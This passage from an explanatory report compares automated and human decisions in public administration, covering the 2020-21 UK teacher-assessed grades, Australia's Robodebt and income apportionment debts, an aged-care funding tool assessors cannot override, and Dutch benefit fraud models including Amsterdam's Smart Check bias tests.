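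At GCSE, by contrast, the algorithm had left the share of private-school entries with a grade 7 or above almost unchanged from 2019. With the final grades, that share rose by 10.7 points, about twice the 5.2-point rise at comprehensives. But the share of A level entries with a C or above rose less at private schools (8.6 points) than at further education colleges (16.3 points), because most private-school students would have got a C anyway.

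A study led by Konstantina Maragkou of the University of Cambridge compares students more carefully, covering 941,708 university applicants from 2017 to 2020 and ten A level subjects. Teachers had predicted grades for the 2020 applicants before the pandemic, so the researchers could compare the gap between predicted and final grades with that gap in earlier years. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* reports that grades rose by about a third of a grade on average, ranging from 0.19 of a grade in economics to 0.41 in English literature. The rise was larger for private school students than for state school students in every subject. In psychology, it was 0.41 of a grade for private school students and 0.25 for state school students.

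Among state schools, those with the most disadvantaged students also had larger rises than average. Maragkou and her colleagues attribute this to lower starting grades, which left more room to go up. So the switch to teachers' grades raised results more at both ends of the social scale than in the middle.

Ninomiya used university application records from nearly 4,000 schools to compare similar students who took A levels at the same school in different years. Private schools again raised grades the most, at every level of school performance, and increased their generosity the most in 2021. Sixth-form colleges were less generous than other state schools in both years, and differences in students or subjects did not explain this. The differences between stronger and weaker schools were mostly in subjects where marking depends more on judgment. This is consistent with Ofqual's check, which found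 a larger gap between the two sets of grades in English than in mathematics.

Schools that had graded strictly in 2020 tended to loosen in 2021, while most of the others stayed about as generous as before. By then, teachers at strict schools had seen that students at other schools got better grades, and might have felt that continuing to grade strictly was unfair to their own. Teachers also faced direct pressure. *The impact of COVID-19 on mathematical entry competencies* (Hodds, 2023) cites research by Golding in which 23% of teachers said they felt pressed to inflate their judgments.

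Some of this convergence may be a statistical artefact. If a school looked unusually strict in 2020 partly by chance, it would probably look closer to average in 2021 even if its teachers graded the same way. Ninomiya adjusted the estimates for noise but does not claim that one year's grading caused the next year's. The 2021 results could also reflect how well each school had taught its students online. Grades clearly rose overall in 2021, but how the rise was spread across schools is less certain.

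Anders, Macmillan and colleagues (2021), in *Pupils with graduate parents received an unfair advantage in their A-level results*, surveyed young people from state schools in England, 300 of whom had been due to take A levels in 2020. Those with a graduate parent were 17 percentage points more likely to say that their teachers' grades were higher than the algorithm's, or 15 points after adjusting for earlier results and background. There was no such difference between students who received free school meals and those who did not.

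With 300 respondents, the margin of error on a difference like this is at least 11 points either way, and the students reported their own grades. Anders and colleagues suggest several explanations, including lobbying by parents and unconscious bias among teachers, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Another possibility is that these students deserved the higher grades and the algorithm had marked them down because of their schools' past results.

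### Why Ofqual found no systematic bias

Ofqual reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020). It compared 2020 results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special needs, free school meals and social class with those of 2018 and 2019. The algorithm's grades would have been closer to the usual pattern, but the final grades changed it only slightly. Stratton and colleagues, also using Ofqual's data, found that student and school characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in A level grades.

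These findings are compatible with the studies of who gained. Individual students differ so much that one type of school can have a clear average advantage even though school type explains very little of the total variation. Stratton and colleagues also found slightly larger rises at private schools and smaller ones at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual asked a narrower question, whether the gaps between groups had changed much from earlier years, and the answer could not establish that the earlier gaps were fair.

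A small average difference can matter a great deal to a student just below a university's requirements. Maragkou's team found that each step up in grade inflation raised an applicant's chance of a place on their first-choice course by 2 to 4.2 percentage points. So a few tenths of a grade across thousands of applicants would have changed where some of them studied, and students with strict teachers would have missed the benefit.

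### What happened at the universities

British universities must accept applicants who meet the conditions of their offers, so the higher grades forced them to take more students. Some of the most competitive courses nearly doubled in size, according to Ninomiya.

Tuckett and colleagues measured whether students ended up on more selective courses than their ability would suggest. They ranked students by their GCSE results and courses by the results of the typical student on them. The share of students on a course within 20 percentiles of their own rank was 67% in 2019 and 66% in 2021. The researchers suggest that, because of teachers' grades, universities also admitted students who would not otherwise have gone, which pushed everybody else up the ranking. A measure based on ranks would miss a general move into more selective courses.

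Before the pandemic, private school students were on courses ranked about ten percentiles higher than those of state school students with similar GCSEs. That gap barely changed in 2020, widened in 2021, and shrank when exams returned in 2022. Men had been on higher-ranked courses than women with similar results, and this gap narrowed in 2020 and 2021, when teachers set the grades.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the 2020 entrants' degree results with those of earlier students. The closest substitute is a forecast by McManus and colleagues, based on the link between earlier teachers' predictions and medical school results. In their model, 13% more of the 2020 entrants than usual would perform at the level of the current bottom tenth, and 16% fewer at the level of the top tenth. Real results should now exist for many of these students and would be a much better test.

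### Lost schooling and inflated grades

A student who struggled at university in 2021 may have had a grade that was too high, or may have missed half of the A level course. Missed teaching is a less likely explanation for the 2020 students, who had done most of their courses by the time schools closed in March. Ninomiya examined the foreign exams that some applicants still took that year and found little sign of lost learning, so nearly all of the 2020 rise in grades probably came from the change in grading.

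New students on Coventry University's mathematical courses take a test that has kept the same 50 questions for more than 30 years. Hodds used it to compare students who had the same A level mathematics grade in different years. Those with an A or A* scored 41.3 on average in 2018 and 41.6 in 2020, so teachers' grades in the first year seem to have meant about the same as earlier exam grades. In 2021 the average fell to 35.3. Students with a B averaged 38.5 in 2018, 38.3 in 2020 and 34.3 in 2021.

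The 2021 fall has two likely causes. Students seem to have missed topics, since they scored lower on calculus, which only the A level course covers, but about as well as before on basic arithmetic. Teachers also still gave them high grades. Hodds's statistical model, which predicts A level grades from the test score and other factors, gives a student from the pandemic years a better chance of an A or A* than a student with the same score from an earlier year, especially in 2021. This doesn't show that teachers marked dishonestly, because the rules required them to assess only what they had taught, so two students with the same grade could have covered different amounts of mathematics.

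The results come from one university, Coventry, where the A and A* groups contain between 24 and 75 students a year. The 2019 score for that group was only 36.6, close to the 2021 score. Hodds thinks the low 2019 score may reflect a change in the syllabus. The test also moved from paper to computer in 2020. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt the 2021 mathematics grades, but they don't measure how inflated those grades were.

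### Courses that students would otherwise have missed

Teachers' grades may have affected 16-year-olds most, because GCSE results determine who can start an A level course. Tuckett and colleagues followed whole year groups in national records and found that the share of students who went on to A levels or courses at the same level rose by four percentage points after the 2020 and 2021 GCSEs. Nearly all of the increase came from students with low or middling results in the national tests at age 11, which the pandemic had not affected. Apprenticeships fell in 2020, though business closures were probably part of the reason.

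Fewer students then finished their courses. Tuckett and colleagues counted students as completing if, within three years, they finished at least 60% of what they had started. Completion fell at every level of earlier attainment, and most among the weakest students. The strongest students would have got in anyway, so the fall among them cannot have much to do with entry requirements and must be mostly due to the pandemic. The extra fall among the weakest could be due to courses that were too hard for them, or to lost schooling, which may have hurt them more.

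To estimate how the additional students had done, the researchers looked at the students with the lowest earlier attainment, in a group equal in size to the increase in student numbers since 2019. More than two-thirds of them completed their courses, compared with 80% to 90% of all students on such courses. This group only approximates the additional students, because some of its members would have got onto the course in any year and some of the additional students will be outside it.

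Even so, the result suggests that the usual entry rules turn away many students who could finish the course, since two-thirds of those who would not have been admitted in a normal year did finish. The other third may have wasted a year or two. Tuckett and colleagues do not recommend dropping the requirements, but they suggest that colleges use discretion when a student narrowly misses them. They conclude that external exams are the fairest way to assess students.

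### Fairness to the individual student

That conclusion is about groups and averages, and defenders of teachers' grades can accept some of the evidence for it. Teachers graded too generously, and their grades were a worse measure of national standards, but they may still have treated individual students more fairly than the algorithm did. The clearest example is a brilliant student at a school where no one had ever got an A*, for whom the national average was irrelevant.

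Stratton and colleagues also argue that an exam measures skill at taking exams as well as knowledge, and that a teacher who has watched a student for two years may be measuring something else that is equally legitimate. Girls did relatively better at A level in 2020, and teachers told Ofqual researchers that boys were more likely to make a last-minute push, which the teachers could not fully account for in advance. By 2026, after several years of exams, boys were again slightly ahead in A and A* grades. Which result is fairer depends on whether a grade should reward two years of work or what a student can do at the end of them.

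Grades that are too low may also do more harm than grades that are too high. Stratton and colleagues cite earlier research in which students whose teachers predicted too low a grade were more likely to attend universities for which they were overqualified, which may reduce their later earnings. A grade that is too high gives a student a chance that may not work out. Maragkou's team cite research suggesting that disadvantaged students who get into more selective universities than their results would predict often earn as much as their better-qualified peers.

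Teachers can be fair to each student and still produce unfair totals. Suppose ten students each have an even chance of a B or a C in the exam. A teacher who gives each of them the benefit of the doubt awards ten Bs, and each grade is reasonable on its own. If they had sat the exam, about five would have got a B. Across the country, such decisions produce a large rise in grades without any cheating.

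That rise mostly disadvantaged students who did not receive the higher grades. Students from 2019 who applied for the same university places as the 2020 students had grades from a tougher year, as the Department for Education had feared. Students in 2023 did not get the extra marks given in the previous two years. Within 2020, a student's grade no longer depended on the results of earlier classes at the school, but it did depend on how generously the school's teachers graded. Students at schools that graded strictly could not control that either.

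## Australian welfare debts after Robodebt, 2016 to 2026

Robodebt, Australia's automated debt notice scheme, calculated debts by averaging each welfare recipient's yearly income. The government stopped the averaging in November 2019 and went back to having staff calculate debts from payslips. But staff were already using another unlawful method, income apportionment, and continued to do so until December 2020. Income apportionment may have affected about seven times as many people as Robodebt, though usually by much smaller amounts.

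Centrelink, which pays federal benefits such as unemployment and student allowances, used both methods. An agency now called Services Australia runs Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services is responsible for the law Centrelink applies.

### How averaging created a debt

Centrelink pays benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to what a person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings themselves. The tax office had employers' figures for the whole year, and Robodebt compared these with the earnings recipients had reported.

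Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lost her job. She claimed benefits from January to June and correctly reported no earnings. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Robodebt would divide the A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each.

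| Invented figures, per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None, no claim | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None, no claim | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, the debt comes to A$5,200, although she told the truth and received exactly what the law allowed. As in Michigan, averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, which many people on benefits don't have.

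### Who had to prove the debt

A gap between the tax office's figure and the earnings a recipient had reported was a sensible reason to check a file. Before Robodebt, a member of staff would do this, and could use the agency's legal powers to ask the employer for records. Robodebt removed this check from most cases. *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023) describes how Centrelink asked recipients to disprove debts it only suspected, and averaged their income if they couldn't. The report is by Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Many notices went out with little or no human involvement, and often without evidence that the person owed anything.

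The woman in the example would have needed payslips showing when she stopped work, possibly from years earlier. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) reports that the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt found that some employers had closed, changed hands or kept poor payroll records. In 2016, the year Robodebt moved fully online, Parliament abolished the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. Centrelink could then ask about any past year, but the law required employers to keep records for only seven years.

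### The end of the scheme and the compensation

In November 2019 the agency stopped raising debts based only on averaged tax data, and the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

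The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to Anderson, the agencies started and continued the scheme without legal changes they knew they needed.

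The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended having a body monitor and audit these decisions, and restoring the six-year limit on recovering debts.

A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and should receive it before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Some people affected by Robodebt had gone without food, and some had died by suicide. The company that funded the class action has gone to an appeals court over its own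 payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### Income apportionment

After November 2019, staff worked from payslips, which are much better evidence than a yearly total. But a payslip often covers days in two benefit fortnights and doesn't say which days the person worked. In these cases staff spread the pay evenly over the days it covered and counted part of it in each fortnight. The law at the time allowed this practice, called income apportionment, only if the person's work and pay were regular.

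Anderson illustrates apportionment with a fictional casual worker whose payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days. She earned A$1,120 of this in one benefit fortnight and A$280 in the next, but apportionment counts A$700 in each. Her benefit is therefore too high for the first fortnight and too low for the second.

Under the invented benefit rules used above, these errors cancel out, and she should receive A$700 in total either way. But someone who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive A$0 and then A$600. Apportionment gives A$200 each fortnight, so the person loses A$200. If the pay is A$1,000 instead, the correct total is A$800 and apportionment gives A$900. The method underpays people who earn too much to receive any benefit in one fortnight, and it can overpay people who would otherwise not use their whole earnings allowance.

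| | Robodebt | Income apportionment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tax office's total for the year | Usually payslips |
| Period over which pay was spread | Usually a year | Usually a week to a month |
| Years of use | 2015 to 2019 | At least 2003 to December 2020 |
| Who produced the debt | Mostly a program | Staff, with calculating software |
| Why it was unlawful, according to Anderson | Agencies went ahead without the law they knew they needed | Agencies misunderstood the law |

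Anderson carefully distinguishes the two methods, but both estimate when a person earned money by assuming that they earned it evenly.

### Whether staff or software did the apportioning

Services Australia's *Earnings Apportionment Tool (EAT)*, a guide for its staff, describes a spreadsheet that worked out a person's average daily pay and added up the days in each fortnight. Staff checked the pay with the employer and typed it in, and the spreadsheet could then upload the details to the person's record. The guide states that the spreadsheet is not a decision-making tool and that staff must decide whether to apply the result. Rudge and O'Donovan trace the use of such software for apportionment to 2003, but the department had been apportioning pay since at least the early 1990s.

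People were involved throughout and had the authority to reject the calculation. They did not stop the practice because their official instructions contained the same mistake as the software. Michigan's investigators had similarly accepted averaged wages. Human oversight is good at catching results that look wrong to a trained person, but these results looked right.

Outsiders raised the problem. Senator Rex Patrick questioned the method in October 2020, and a tribunal ordered Services Australia to recalculate two debts in February 2021. By then, an unrelated law intended to simplify reporting had already ended the practice. Since the law took effect on 7 December 2020, Centrelink has counted pay in the fortnight when the person receives it, so staff need only the date of payment and no longer have to guess which days somebody worked.

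### How many people were affected

Anderson's 2023 investigation found income apportionment unlawful and counted about 13,000 debts under review and 87,000 files that might become debts. He warned that there could be more because he had counted only open files. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) also counted old debts, most of which people had already repaid.

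| What the count covers | People | Debts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | At least 470,000 | About A$1.76 billion |
| Apportionment, open files in 2023 | Not counted | About 100,000, including possible debts | Not counted |
| Apportionment, possible cases since September 2003 | Up to 1.7 million | Not counted here | About A$2.9 billion |
| Apportionment, possible cases since the early 1990s | About 3 million | About 5.5 million | About A$4.4 billion |

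The last two rows are upper limits because Centrelink's computers did not record which debts relied on apportionment, so someone has to check each file. The department examined 970 debts based on earnings and found that 614 (63%) had relied on it. Of these, 409 had enough evidence for staff to recalculate. The debt fell in 272 cases (66%), rose in 126 (31%) and stayed the same in 11. It fell to zero in only 29, and the median change was less than A$100.

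This makes apportionment a much less serious wrong than Robodebt for most people, although a few lost more. The department considers it reasonable and points out that almost nobody challenged it for decades. That is weak evidence, because the median debt of A$330 was too small for most people to take to a tribunal, and they could not have known from a debt notice that the method was unlawful.

### What Centrelink did while the law was uncertain

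From mid-2021, Services Australia stopped raising debts for periods before December 2020 and paused reviews of existing ones, so nobody was deciding these cases. Yet people already repaying a debt had to keep paying until October 2023, when the agency began to pause collection too.

By 2025 the department had paused 16,000 reviews, 6,000 requests for an explanation, 87,000 investigations of possible overpayments and the collection of about 148,000 debts. Some people had trouble getting a loan or a job because of an unresolved debt. The department estimated that if each paused debt or review lowered somebody's quality of life by 0.5%, the harm would amount to A$196 million a year.

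In *Accountability in Action* (2023), Anderson criticised the delay and suggested that the agencies consider cancelling debts on a large scale. The pause affected only debts from old periods, and staff continued to raise debts for later ones. It is harder to establish how many they raised each year and how accurate those debts were. There is good evidence about staff accuracy only for the older debts.

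### How accurate the staff were

Between November 2023 and February 2024, 46 staff examined a random sample of 2,150 old records, which included arrears payments and tribunal decisions as well as debts. Services Australia had given them refresher training, written instructions and a calculator for past entitlements. Checkers found mistakes in 194 of 506 recalculations (38%) and in 217 of 722 decisions (30%) about whether a case involved apportionment.

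This is one of the few direct measurements of how well people do a job that a scandal had returned to them, and the result is poor. However, the checkers were colleagues, not a court, and some of the mistakes may have been small. The 30% figure probably overstates the error rate of experienced staff, because checkers looked at everybody's first few records and only some of the later ones. The most important limit is that these cases were old and difficult. Staff may well calculate debts for periods after December 2020 more accurately, because those debts are simpler.

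Robodebt has no equivalent error rate. Every debt based only on an average was unlawful, even if the person really had been overpaid, so the refunds do not show how many people owed nothing.

More careful human work was often impossible. Under instructions published by Right to Know, a website for freedom of information requests, staff had to use evidence of daily earnings if they could find any. They found enough to use daily earnings throughout only 21 of 457 completed recalculations. In 413, they counted pay on the date the person received it. Paper files took 12 weeks to arrive from the archive, and 20 were missing.

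The work was also slow. Finished cases took an average of 1.5 to 4.5 hours, depending on their type, without staff contacting any employers. The department estimates that doing everything required takes 7.5 hours for a simple debt and 30 for a complex one. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts involved apportionment, and all of those were simple, recalculating them would take about 26 million hours, or a year's work for some 15,000 people. Hiring more staff would not solve the problem quickly, because few people have the expertise.

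### What the courts and Parliament decided

Matthew Chaplin, who worked irregular shifts at a grocery store while receiving a student allowance, challenged his debt as far as the High Court. He had reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and a tribunal accepted that he had not meant to claim too much. In 2019 tax data revealed the error, and Centrelink used apportionment to calculate a debt of A$911.98. His payslips showed how many hours he had worked but not on which days, and his employer had not kept records of the days. When the department later counted his pay in the fortnight he received it, the debt fell to A$806.16.

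Chaplin argued that Centrelink could not count the money at all unless it could show in which fortnight he had earned it. In July 2025 the Federal Court rejected this argument two to one. The majority thought Parliament could not have intended somebody who under-reported income to benefit from missing records. Justice Geoffrey Kennett, who dissented, held that the correct benefit for a fortnight does not change when documents disappear. He thought an official should not demand money unless satisfied that the person was overpaid that amount.

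Rudge and O'Donovan agreed with Kennett. The majority had relied partly on a private-law rule that helps a claimant whose opponent has made a loss harder to prove. But they argued that Chaplin's mistake had not caused the gap in the evidence. Centrelink had not collected the dates at the time, although it had the power to demand them, and it raised the debt four years later.

On 17 June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal. *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) holds that, for periods before December 2020, pay counts in the fortnight when the person received it if it is not known when they earned it. The decision-maker must still be satisfied that the person received the income in that fortnight, and a yearly total cannot establish that, so the ruling does not vindicate Robodebt.

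Parliament had already made past apportionment valid through an Act passed on 26 November 2025, 20 days after the High Court agreed to hear the case. The Act covers income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). It lets the government keep what people repaid and collect what they still owe. In exchange, people with affected debts from September 2003 onwards can claim a one-off payment of A$200 to A$600 for each such debt.

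The department had considered cancelling all the debts, but objected that 37% of those in its sample had not involved apportionment and that many of the others were too low. This is a fair objection to full refunds but a less persuasive defence of the payments, which depend on the size of the debt rather than on what each person lost. People must also apply, though many probably don't know that their debt was affected. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) urges the government to contact them. The scheme closes on 29 January 2027, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026).

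The Act does not address criminal convictions. Prosecutors have identified 159 people prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts involved apportionment, and have not reviewed earlier years. Two of them were still in prison in November 2023. Anyone who accepts a payment must release the government from all liability, which Rudge and O'Donovan fear could prevent criminal appeals.

### An aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

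In November 2025, the same month Parliament passed that Act, the government began using the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people get at home. An assessor enters information about the person's health and circumstances, then an algorithm with fixed rules assigns a funding level and another algorithm decides the person's priority. The assessor cannot change the results. Early guidance had promised that assessors could override the funding level, but the department removed that option before the launch, according to Lauren Liao, who writes for the website Aged Care Guide.

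After an investigation that began in April 2026, the Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, and that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's recommendations on review, transparency and auditing. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.

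The department defends standard rules as a consistent and fair way to share limited money, much as Arkansas officials defended their care formula. It also cited 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and the law.

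Nobody yet knows whether the tool is less accurate than the assessors would be. The investigation did not test whether its results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The case for an override therefore rests on helping people who receive obviously unsuitable results. Allegheny County's screeners often corrected mistakes of that kind.

The Ombudsman wants a law that would let officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review should report in the first half of that year.

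### How long the lesson held

The government accepted the Royal Commission's call for a law on automated decisions and a body to monitor them, but had delivered neither by September 2026. That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a private member's bill to create both. *No more Robodebt* (2026), by Caitlin Wright, quotes Chaney's complaint that "the memory of Robodebt slowly fades from this place". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has its own plan to regulate such decisions, which the Attorney-General is to lead. The government had also not restored the six-year limit on recovering debts by June 2026.

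Centrelink does not seem to have gone back to averaging yearly income in the seven years since the withdrawal. The law of December 2020 helped, since it gave staff a date to look up and left little need for an average. No such law backed the broader lesson that a person should be able to correct an automated decision. Six years after the withdrawal, and 28 months after the Royal Commission's report, a federal department introduced a tool whose results its own assessors could not change. The promised override suggests that officials remembered the lesson when they designed the tool, but they were free to drop the override because the lesson was still only a recommendation.

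## Dutch benefit fraud models and the caseworkers who replaced them, 2020 to 2026

Amsterdam is one of the few institutions to have tested its staff and its algorithm for bias in the same way. It did so while developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Both the caseworkers and the model's first version were biased, though against different groups. In November 2023 the city dropped the model and kept using caseworkers. Its officials had built Smart Check partly to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

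### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax administration, which ran the benefit, used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on past applications and gave each new one a score. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why a score was high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

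A high score led only to a check. The worst damage came afterwards, from the repayment rules. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, if a year of childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €11,000, and a mother had receipts for only €700 of her €1,000 share, officials would demand the full €11,000 back. A proportional rule would have cut the benefit by 2.5%, the unproven part of the bill, and she would have owed €275.

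As with Robodebt, the person accused had to find the evidence. The Council of State, the highest court for disputes of this kind, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the normal repayment plan. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

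Staff could do the same harm without the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of a few hundred families because they used the same childminding agency. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the harm, and a second inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the families were flagged by the model and how many by staff, so the harm cannot be divided exactly. The law and the officials who applied it probably account for most of the severity of the harm, and the model for part of its unequal distribution. Even with a perfectly fair model, parents with a missing receipt would still have gone into debt. With a proportional repayment rule, the biased model would still have been discriminatory, but many of the families it picked would have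 faced an unnecessary check and a small correction instead of ruin.

A court ruling ended the use of another Dutch fraud system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before the government fell. SyRI combined data such as work, tax, benefit, debt and housing records, and produced reports on people with a raised risk of fraud. Officials used it on selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the residents could check how it worked. The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI. The ruling provides no evidence on whether SyRI found fraud better than inspectors did, because the court did not need to decide that.

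### The benefits agency since 2020

The tax administration's benefits branch, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, stopped using its risk classification model in 2020. It is hard to tell how staff have chosen cases to check since then, or how often they have chosen badly. A formal evaluation of the agency's work from 2021 to 2025 went to parliament only on 4 December 2026 (1848.nl, *Beleidsreactie periodieke rapportage Toeslagen*, 2026), so outside researchers have had no time to test it.

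The agency soon returned to using algorithms. Since 2022 it has used one called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before the debt grows. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, and the algorithm had found the great majority of them. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported serious flaws. Fraud investigators at the agency could read advisers' notes on their conversations with parents, so a parent who accepted help could be giving them evidence. In December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register of government algorithms, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

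After the scandal, people also had to decide which parents deserved compensation, and there is more evidence about this work. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which estimated that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million. The estimate comes from seven people closely involved in the assessments, not from an audit. NRC also saw internal emails and memos, and reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored several warnings. The ministry will not ask for the money back. If the sources are right, victim counts based on official recognition are too high.

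Officials who had treated honest parents as cheats now accepted doubtful claims, so the parents who had really suffered waited longer. Parents who seek further damages can either fill in an online form, which may bring an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, although both routes apply the same principles. SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)).

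Some parents still cannot find out what officials recorded about them. On 25 November 2026, the Council of State ordered Dienst Toeslagen to provide more information in cases where it had refused a payment to parents who suspected it had labelled them "intent or gross negligence" (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026).

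### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Dutch cities run the main welfare benefit for people without enough income. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during an investigation. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. It has also discontinued its Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

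Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first selection of cases to investigate. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised a score. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

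Some of these choices came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the developers used the committee's comments to remove potentially discriminatory inputs. In March 2022, the committee still asked the city to stop the project. It argued that processing everybody's data to find fraud was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project.

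### One model, several measures of bias

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined Smart Check with unusually good material, having obtained several versions of the model from the city. Privacy law barred them from seeing applicants' records, so they designed tests that the city ran, and the city gave them only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this method required trust, and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the figures largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports.

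The table gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The results conflict because the data counted a larger share of non-Dutch applications as needing investigation, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch ones, as calculated from the table. When these shares differ, a model that makes mistakes normally cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure.

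The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. This choice is reasonable, but it is not the only one, and the law does not settle which measure to use. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report on fairness tests, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

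### How the caseworkers scored

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

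The developers then reweighted the training examples. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model learned between a migration background and a faulty application, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared on the same test. They did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained.

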